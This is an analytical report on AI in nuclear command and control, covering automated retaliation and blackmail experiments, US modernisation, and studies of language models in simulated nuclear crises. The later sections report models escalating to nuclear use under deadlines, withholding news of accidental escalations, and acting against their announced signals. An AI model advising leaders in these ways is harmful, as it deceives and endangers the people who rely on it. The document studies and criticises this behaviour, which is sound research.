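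An adversary could also attack the software. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who had found a cyber weakness in the opponent's NC3 exploited it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that held such a cyber weapon launched a nuclear attack. A dead hand would add a particularly tempting target, because disabling it could make a first strike look safer.

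How much these objections matter depends on what would trigger the system. If it fired on warning, most of its launches could be responses to false alarms, because real attacks are so rare, and no president would be there to doubt the alert. If it waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the command link, as Perimeter did, false alarms would be much less dangerous, but AI would add little because simple sensors can detect an explosion. AI would also not help against a stealthy missile that no sensor had detected. A president threatened with a surprise attack most needs a command link that survives, which the United States can pursue with hardened communications and alternative commanders.

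### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the proposed American systems are defensive, since they would retaliate only for a nuclear attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a state could use the same kind of system for conquest. The state might seize territory and announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone came to the victim's aid.

A threat like this is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal if both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because a computer doesn't take the risk of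 retaliation into account unless its designers programme it to.

To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia under Vladimir Putin has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Participants read one or more versions of a Russian warning to NATO:

- In the ambiguous threat, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and does not mention nuclear weapons.
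- In the human-controlled threat, he says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe if NATO does so. He keeps the final decision.
- In the automated threat, he makes the same threat but announces that AI will launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

With both explicit threats, participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they read that intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on.

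The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured how credible they found the threat. They also said whether they would support British participation in such strikes, which measured their willingness to back down. Separately, they estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did nothing.

The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 British citizens. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read each of the explicit threats. Naming nuclear weapons had a large effect by itself. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent after the ambiguous threat to 56 percent after an explicit one, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

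In results published in *International Organization*, people who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20 percent compared with 10.9 percent. But between 42 and 47 percent of people supported crossing it, whichever explicit threat they had read.

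Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the wording had made the contrast too sharp by stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. For the second study, in February 2024, they removed that sentence and the matching sentence in the human-controlled version, and recruited about 1,060 more citizens. The automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

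The third study, in October 2024, used the softer wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent for both explicit threats, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. But automation did make them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 percent of the time.

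| Effect of automation, compared with the human-controlled threat | 800 citizens (2023) | About 1,060 citizens (2024) | 117 MPs (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher (20% strongly opposed to crossing the line, against 10.9%) | No significant difference | Higher (support for crossing the line 9 points lower) |
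| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence that automation gives an advantage "somewhat inconsistent". They are less careful in their magazine article, where they write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, though only the first sample showed both effects.

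The result for the MPs also fits Schwartz and Horowitz's theory poorly. The theory holds that automation makes people back down because it makes the threat easier to believe, but the MPs became more willing to back down without believing the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and so chose the safer course, or that they thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The nine-percentage-point difference also amounts to only ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. On the full seven-point scale, making the threat explicit shifted the MPs' support about twice as far (0.39 points) as automating it did (0.18).

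The public and the MPs also disagreed about accidents. The public thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation, while the MPs' average estimate rose only from 26.3 to 28.2 percent, which was not a significant change. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before deploying such a system. If so, politicians might be less reluctant than the public to build one.

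### How a target could know the system is on

The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin was not bluffing about the computer. A real government would have to find out for itself whether such a threat was a bluff, and the answer might depend on a setting in a guarded command post.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a government treats a claim it disbelieves as an ordinary human-controlled threat, and let *q* be the probability it gives to the system really being on. Then:

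added credibility = q × (credibility of a confirmed automated threat − credibility of a human-controlled threat)

Based on the 12.3-point difference in the first study, a government that gave the claim a 50 percent chance of being true would raise its estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by about six points, and one that gave it a 25 percent chance would raise its estimate by about three. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a doubtful claim can help the state making the threat, as long as the other side thinks it might be true. That is reasonable, but a small gain may not justify such a dangerous machine. An obvious bluff about the computer could also weaken the threat overall by making the rest of it less believable.

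They suggest that a state could make its claim more convincing by testing the system, announcing it publicly or telling the target in private. The Soviet experience is discouraging, because American intelligence watched the test of November 1984 but, Blair says, it seemed unremarkable at the time. About 25 years later, when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The Soviets had not tried to advertise the system, so a state that wanted others to notice would probably do better. But demonstrating that a computer can launch a missile does not show that the computer will be in control during a later crisis, or that the leader has no hidden way to switch it off.

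A leader would have good reason to keep an off switch, because it would preserve most of the threat's value at much less risk. The target would know this and should discount any claim that the system has no off switch. Inspection might settle the matter, but it would also show the target how to disable or deceive the system. According to Thompson, the Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans could disable it.

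The survey respondents were also not making the decision themselves. A prime minister in a real crisis would have secret intelligence, military advice and allies to consult, and few MPs are nuclear specialists. Public opinion could still matter, and *Atomic Responsiveness* reports experimental evidence that it can enable and constrain officials' preferences on nuclear use. The studies also cover only one country and one scenario, in which Britain had a treaty obligation to defend the victim.

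The studies also do not consider whether a leader would agree to give up control. In the Estonian scenario, a false reading from Russian early warning could start a nuclear war that Putin did not want. Soviet leaders considered a publicly announced automatic mode to deter an attack on themselves, a much easier goal than blackmail, and still rejected it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted from more realistic threats, which seems right in the case of automated blackmail.

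A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike and had few weapons likely to survive one would have a stronger motive to automate retaliation. It could build the system for defence, as the Soviet Union did, and later realize it could also be used as a threat. Russia, which has the precedent of Perimeter, has not joined the other major nuclear powers in pledging to keep humans in control of launch decisions.

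## AI in nuclear command and control today

Most of the software that American officials describe does narrow jobs, such as merging sensor data or predicting equipment failures. It is far from a "dead hand", a system that would launch a retaliatory strike automatically. The officials' plans mainly concern using AI to help prepare decisions, which they say a person will always make. The details are largely secret, and the public evidence ranges from Senate testimony to job advertisements.

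### The American modernisation programme

Many parts of the American NC3 network still use analogue technology, which the Pentagon is replacing with digital equipment. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the main purchases, which include infrared satellites to detect launches, a ground system called FORGE to handle their data, and communications satellites that should replace the current ones by the 2030s. The communications satellites have an open design so that engineers can add AI later. Digital equipment makes it easier to add any software, but it also gives hackers more ways in.

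The commander of Strategic Command has led this work since 2018, and Admiral Richard Correll took over the post in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, thinks too many other organisations still share the responsibility.

Official language about AI has changed quickly. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI and promised only to adapt new technology for "information display and data analysis". In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, see the change as a sign that adoption is gaining momentum.

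Cotton also said in October 2024 that AI would help integrate conventional and nuclear forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll later told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising NC3.

These statements describe aims but mention hardly any products. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

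### What is in use and what is only proposed

Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, is one of the few tools that public sources name. Data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors used to stay in separate systems, and Pathfinder merges it into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner, citing a 2021 press report, write that it helps operators assess threats faster. Operators still need access to the separate feeds, because checking separate feeds exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

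Missile early warning relies on programs with fixed rules. Nuclear planners have generally preferred software that always gives the same output for the same input, because engineers can check it. Language models often lack this consistency, since they can give different answers to the same question.

Scharre and Depp (2026) add that work continues on using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The table sorts the main American uses by how far along they are.

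| Function | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising missile launches in sensor data | In use, with fixed rules | Mishra and Reiner |
| Merging sensor data at NORAD | In use | Mishra and Reiner |
| Predicting equipment failures | Reported in use | Mishra and Reiner |
| Defending NC3 against cyberattack | In development | Scharre and Depp |
| Picking out missile tracks from clutter | In development (experiments by the Missile Defense Agency) | Hays |
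| Rerouting messages when links fail | Proposed | Hays |
| Drafting options and simulating an adversary's reactions | Proposed | Hays |
| Estimating which forces survived an attack | Proposed | Hays |
| Ordering a launch | Ruled out by American commanders | Hays |

### How fast adoption is moving

Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. It has used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

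The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming picture, based partly on job advertisements. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer to simplify command and control at Strategic Command. Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher at the command's Nebraska headquarters to work on AI for the nuclear deterrence mission. Another company wanted someone to help model Strategic Command's planning and decisions.

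The advertisements show that contractors are hiring, which is weaker evidence than a working system would be. One of the other jobs in the article was in mission planning for the Tomahawk, a conventional cruise missile. Scharre and Depp's judgement therefore seems sound for NC3 itself. It is less reassuring about what a president will be told, because the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence analysis and planning, and both feed into nuclear decisions.

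Missile defence could also bring AI into nuclear command and control if software bought to aim interceptors ends up supplying the warning that reaches the president. Companies are offering AI tracking software for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll wrote that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on the shield's requirements, including threat warning and attack assessment.

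### From a satellite image to the president's briefing

Hays explains NC3 through an imagined crisis over the Baltic. In it, Russia disperses its mobile missiles, and American satellites detect ambiguous heat signatures before any launch. A satellite image from such a crisis might show vehicles leaving a missile base.

In a hypothetical case, an image classifier at an intelligence agency labels vehicles in a picture as missile launchers, with a score of 70%. An analyst looks at the picture, agrees, and writes that launchers are probably dispersing. A colleague uses a language model to condense this report and twenty others into a page, and the model omits the word "probably". The page goes into an assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data Strategic Command uses to inform its leaders, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Planners at Strategic Command then drop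 the options that assumed the launchers were still at their base.

That night a satellite reports a missile launch. The head of Strategic Command has about a minute to brief the president, and spends part of it explaining that Russia had been dispersing its launchers. No software has handled the launch order, and a person approved every step. But the briefing presents the dispersal as fact when it rests on a 70% score, and that score has also removed some of the choices.

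An intelligence tool with no connection to the warning system could change a president's confidence in an alert as much as a hundredfold cut in false alarms would. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, raising the estimated daily chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 increased the probability that the same alert was real from 9% to 91%. Leaders would raise that estimate because of intelligence reports.

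Such a tool would also fall outside some of the checks on NC3. The Pentagon formally certifies the main warning satellites for nuclear use, to ensure they work as intended even under attack. Hays notes that the Pentagon is now deploying newer sensor networks that may contribute to NC3 without that certification, and he asks how much weight their data should get. The question applies even more to an analyst's summarising program. The rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm a missile attack does not cover reports about the enemy's preparations. If one classifier supplied both the analyst's report and the planners' map, the two would appear to confirm each other.

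Omissions by the software are even harder to catch, because an adviser can question a doubtful sentence in a briefing but not a report that the software ranked too low for anyone to read. Hays rates automated sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk because it could bias leaders' decisions. He gives his highest risk rating to advice on escalation that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

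Cotton promised the Senate that a person would stay involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond launch orders to the information a president receives. But an analyst's approval of an AI-generated summary would satisfy it, and automation bias could lead the analyst to approve the summary with too little scrutiny.

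### Whether faster options give a leader more time

In a sudden attack, software that generated options faster would save little time, because the president chooses mostly from plans that Strategic Command has already prepared. Extra options could even use up time. A president with seven minutes to decide has more than two minutes for each of three options, but only 42 seconds for each of ten. Staff would have to shorten the list or let the software rank it, and most presidents would probably look hardest at the first option.

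Faster planning would help more in a crisis that lasted hours or days. Strategic Command already tailors options to events, a process it calls adaptive nuclear planning. Software might let it offer a limited response that would otherwise not be ready in time, giving the president an option between a large strike and nothing. Hays suggests designers could present trade-offs between courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice. He also thinks clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more advisers.

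One proposal is to use AI after an attack to work out which forces and communication links have survived. This might relieve the pressure on a president to launch quickly more than gaining a few minutes would. A president who expected to know soon what was left would have less reason to fire before the incoming warheads landed. However, this would work only if the president trusted the system beforehand, and nobody can test it under a real nuclear attack.

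A plan to strike mobile launchers works only while they remain near where a satellite last detected them. The New Republic describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes to stop missiles before launch. If software found launchers and produced a plan to destroy them within minutes, a leader might have to decide almost as quickly as in a missile attack, even though nobody had fired.

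### Limited use, or a risk assessment first

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) for using AI to predict how an adversary would react. He accepts that models have readily used nuclear weapons in simulated wars, and he would never let one decide whether to use them. He wants commanders to treat AI forecasts as one input among several.

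Peters imagines American forces destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model of China's leaders, aims and forces might then give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

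The 10% figure would be hard to verify because there is no record of similar attacks to check it against. The New Republic reports that software from Rhombus Power, an American company with an Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78%, but this means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. A program that forecast "no nuclear attack" every day would have been right every time so far, but it could never warn of an attack.

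The best argument for Peters's proposal is that human planners lack the same evidence. Working with a model could make planners state their assumptions and could bring up reactions they had overlooked. The model's percentages deserve much less trust, especially for ranking options. Suppose, for illustration, that every option carries a 12% risk of a nuclear response, the total in Peters's example, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The lowest of three estimates would average about 8.6%, and the lowest of twenty about 4.5%. The option that looked safest would be as dangerous as the others and would rank first only because its risk had been underestimated most. Generating more options would make that underestimate larger on average.

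The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard assessment of any AI the government wants to add to NC3 or use to maintain warheads. Assessors would measure how often a model invented information under realistic conditions. They would observe whether operators deferred to it too easily when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it, for instance by corrupting its training data. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would carry out the assessments.

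These tests would catch many faults and could show whether officers treated a forecast like Peters's as a fact, but they could not establish whether China would respond as forecast. Strategic Command would also be helping to judge tools it wanted to use, so an outside assessor seems necessary. More seriously, the proposal covers NC3 and warhead maintenance but gives no role to the intelligence agencies, whose software could shape a briefing long before it reached Strategic Command.

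It seems right to assess software that advises on nuclear options before using it, because waiting does little harm when nobody can yet measure the benefit. There is less reason to wait with software that predicts antenna failures, because engineers can check its predictions within months and a mistake usually means an unnecessary repair.

### Other nuclear states

American officials testify to Congress and advertise contracts, which gives outsiders some evidence to check, but China and Russia publish far less about their command systems. Hays expects both countries to add increasingly sophisticated AI to NC3 and wants American planners to prepare for automated systems that react to each other. This forecast does not establish what either country has already installed.

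AI might be useful to China for its early-warning satellites and fast alerts, but these systems don't show whether China is using any. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Perimeter, Russia's best-known automated system, does not show that Russia uses modern AI in NC3. According to The New Republic, China and Russia have jointly condemned the left-of-launch part of Golden Dome, so they are at least paying attention to what American software might make possible.

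Mishra and Reiner write that most nuclear-armed states have policies requiring a human to authorise nuclear use. Such policies, including those of Britain and France, contain little information about the software used to prepare the decision. Israel has used an AI system called Gospel to recommend conventional targets, but this does not show whether its nuclear forces use AI. North Korea discloses less than any of these states.

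AI may already have influenced a crisis between India and Pakistan from outside either country's NC3. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation, and that this helped to calm a flare-up. The company has a commercial interest in making this claim. If the claim is true, a wrong assessment could influence a crisis in the same way just as easily.

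## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Using AI to forecast an adversary's reactions, as Peters proposes, makes sense only if the model reasons well about nuclear crises. Researchers have tested language models by having them play national leaders or their advisers in simulated crises. They are concerned about the advice that models might give to staff, and do not want models to decide on nuclear use.

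### The first experiments

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations of a two-week crisis, each with one model playing all eight countries. Each day the model chose every country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in Rivera's study escalated, often suddenly, and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated most. In RLHF, people score a model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer.

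The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game simulating a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that the models' answers "can be" more aggressive, and notes that the game had no nuclear options. The comparison therefore can't show whether experts would use nuclear weapons less readily than models, and the later nuclear studies didn't compare models with humans.

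### A nuclear game between models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published his simulation in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model:

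1. assesses the crisis and its opponent;
2. forecasts the opponent's next action;
3. announces what it intends to do, which Payne calls its signal;
4. chooses what it will actually do, which need not match the signal.

Both models choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's move until the next turn. The program then shifts territory towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and it shifts more territory when the gap between the two actions is wider. A side wins outright when it leads by five points. Otherwise, the side with more territory wins when time runs out.

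The models chose from 30 actions on an "escalation ladder", which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. He scored the rungs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that raised them by one to three rungs. The program disclosed the accident only to the model whose action had changed.

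### What the 95% counts

Most press reports led with how often the models used nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of the games, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* described at least one detonation in 20 of the 21. Live Science ran a similar headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. This reading matches Payne's own account, since King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* quotes him on "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games.

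Payne's paper reports two different results of 95%. In 95% of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which Payne labels tactical use, in 95% of games as well. The press figure matches this second result.

But some of the rungs above 450 are threats. At rung 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. A model that jumped straight to 850 would count towards "tactical use" without having fired anything. Payne mentions three such threats that did not have the full effect on territory, which under his rules means neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, the number of games with a nuclear strike could be as low as 17.

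| Highest rung reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three occasions |

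The models also chose nuclear strikes less often than the headlines imply, because a game counts as nuclear even if it has only one strike in 40 turns. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at rung 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 70 of roughly 650 choices, or 11%.

Only one of the three strategic nuclear wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario that stated the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear attack. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose rungs 725 and 950, and accidents raised them to 1,000.

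Even 17 games out of 21 is a very high rate, given that no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, or that they may have learned from Cold War writing that treated small nuclear weapons as usable. He adds that the human record may be misleading, because luck may partly explain eighty years without nuclear use in a crisis between great powers.

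No model in the tournament used any of the ladder's eight ways to back down, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the game discourages concessions. The less escalatory side loses territory, and the scenarios included repeated warnings that backing down would bring defections by allies or further challenges. However, the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, which differed greatly from model to model. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn four and ended on turn seven.

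### Games with a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, announced at the start. The results against other models were almost reversed between the two sets of games.

| Games won against other models | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
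| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour more than the other models did when games had a deadline. Its highest rung in a typical game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, and it reached 450 or higher in every game with a deadline. In a contest over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn and won after choosing a tactical nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

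Claude played similarly in both kinds of game, and its highest rung was typically about 850. It lost mainly because GPT-5.2 had become more dangerous. In one game, Claude led by almost four points one turn before the deadline and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won outright.

This is the most important of Payne's results for nuclear decision-making, because a model that seems cautious in ordinary testing might give very different advice when time is short. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of time, because the deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. One stated that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and another that the regime would be overthrown and "all options must be considered". The mining contest is better evidence of a time effect, since nobody's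 survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds provide the right comparison, but he leaves them out of his breakdown by scenario.

The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all four of its open-ended games were among the six it lost. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 3%. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but a few more games could change that conclusion.

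The deadline also favoured escalation because nothing happened after the last turn, so a losing player could fire without suffering retaliation. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the phrase "no future turn to recover". In a real war, the other side would still have missiles and the leader would have to face the consequences. The deadlines were measured in turns, and each model could complete all its reasoning on every turn. The experiment therefore tested how models act when defeat is about to become final. It did not test whether they reason worse in a hurry, which matters more for a president with seven minutes to decide.

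### Bluffs and accidents

At low levels of escalation, Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini was unreliable at every level, and its actions matched its signals only half the time. It often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the prompt had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. In response to this kind of objection, Payne says that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role.

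Nuclear strikes rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only four of the 28 actions at rung 450 or higher.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts encouraged models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some of their private reasoning described how a reputation for recklessness might be useful. The opponents usually treated accidents as deliberate. This was reasonable, because they had only the other side's record and statements to go on, whereas the officers in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check separate sensors. The models' failure to disclose their accidents is more worrying, because an adviser that judged silence advantageous might discourage a leader from sending the message that could stop a war.

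### A benchmark of nuclear advice

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked models for advice in August 2026 instead of having them compete. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation, and 25 each on arms control, on stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and on whether a state should build its own. The researchers varied which country was asking and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing 380,560 responses.

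In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There is no correct answer, so the benchmark measures what models tend to recommend and how consistently.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use (escalation) | Nuclear use (escalation) | Prompts on which all five runs agreed (escalation) | Declined to cooperate (arms control) |
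|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.75% | 25% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.65% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 1.93% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 0.98% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.74% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.89% | 37% | 52% |

The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23% of their answers on escalation. Choosing at random would have produced 40%, since two of the five options were nuclear. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

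GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it single questions, but it reached tactical nuclear use or higher on the escalation ladder in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. The scenarios are not identical, but the difference is so large that the form of the test must matter a great deal. A government that tested the model only with single questions would have judged it very restrained.

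The answers were also unstable. All five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the latter figure was 42%. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

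The country a model advised affected its answers more than added pressure did. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by four to eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling the differences between countries bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The differences are still a problem for Peters's idea of simulating an adversary, because the benchmark cannot show whether a model that predicts North Korean threats has learned North Korea's strategy or a stereotype.

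### Answers on arms control

Models that were cautious in a crisis did not always favor arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of answers, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 chose to cooperate more often than not. The models agreed far more about building nuclear weapons, which all of them advised against at least 99% of the time. Testing a model only in crises would therefore be of little use in predicting how it would advise a treaty negotiator.

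The country mattered here too. Among the nuclear-armed states, refusals ranged from 59% of answers for the United Kingdom to 82% for North Korea.

These results probably exaggerate the models' reluctance, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and let the models propose an alternative. Models took this option in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is much closer to how states negotiate. Every arms control prompt also included a sentence or phrase giving an official's opinion. In a scenario about a nuclear test ban, the official warned that joining might give rivals an advantage. The researchers did not test a version without these opinions, so their effect is unknown.

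The order of the answers also influenced some models. Llama chose the second of two arms control options 65% of the time, although their order was random. If its other answers were evenly split between the two positions, about 30% of its answers depended on the option's position rather than its content. For GPT-5.2, which chose the second option 62% of the time, the figure would be about 24%. Jensen and colleagues do not consider this a major concern. Randomising the order protects the averages in their study, but the answer to a single question about a treaty could still depend on which option came second.

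### Making models less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that users can control much of this behaviour with simple changes. They repeated the version of Rivera's game that starts without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected it to be harder to restrain than the models in the original study. Each action received an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

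The researchers first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation, another told the model to consider how to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others, and a third told it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
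|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | n/a |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear use also fell to zero after the instruction to consider de-escalation was added. Before the change, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. Those six could have come from only one or two games, so the drop to zero is weaker evidence of the instruction's effect than the lower average score. The countries still escalated over the two weeks, but less steeply.

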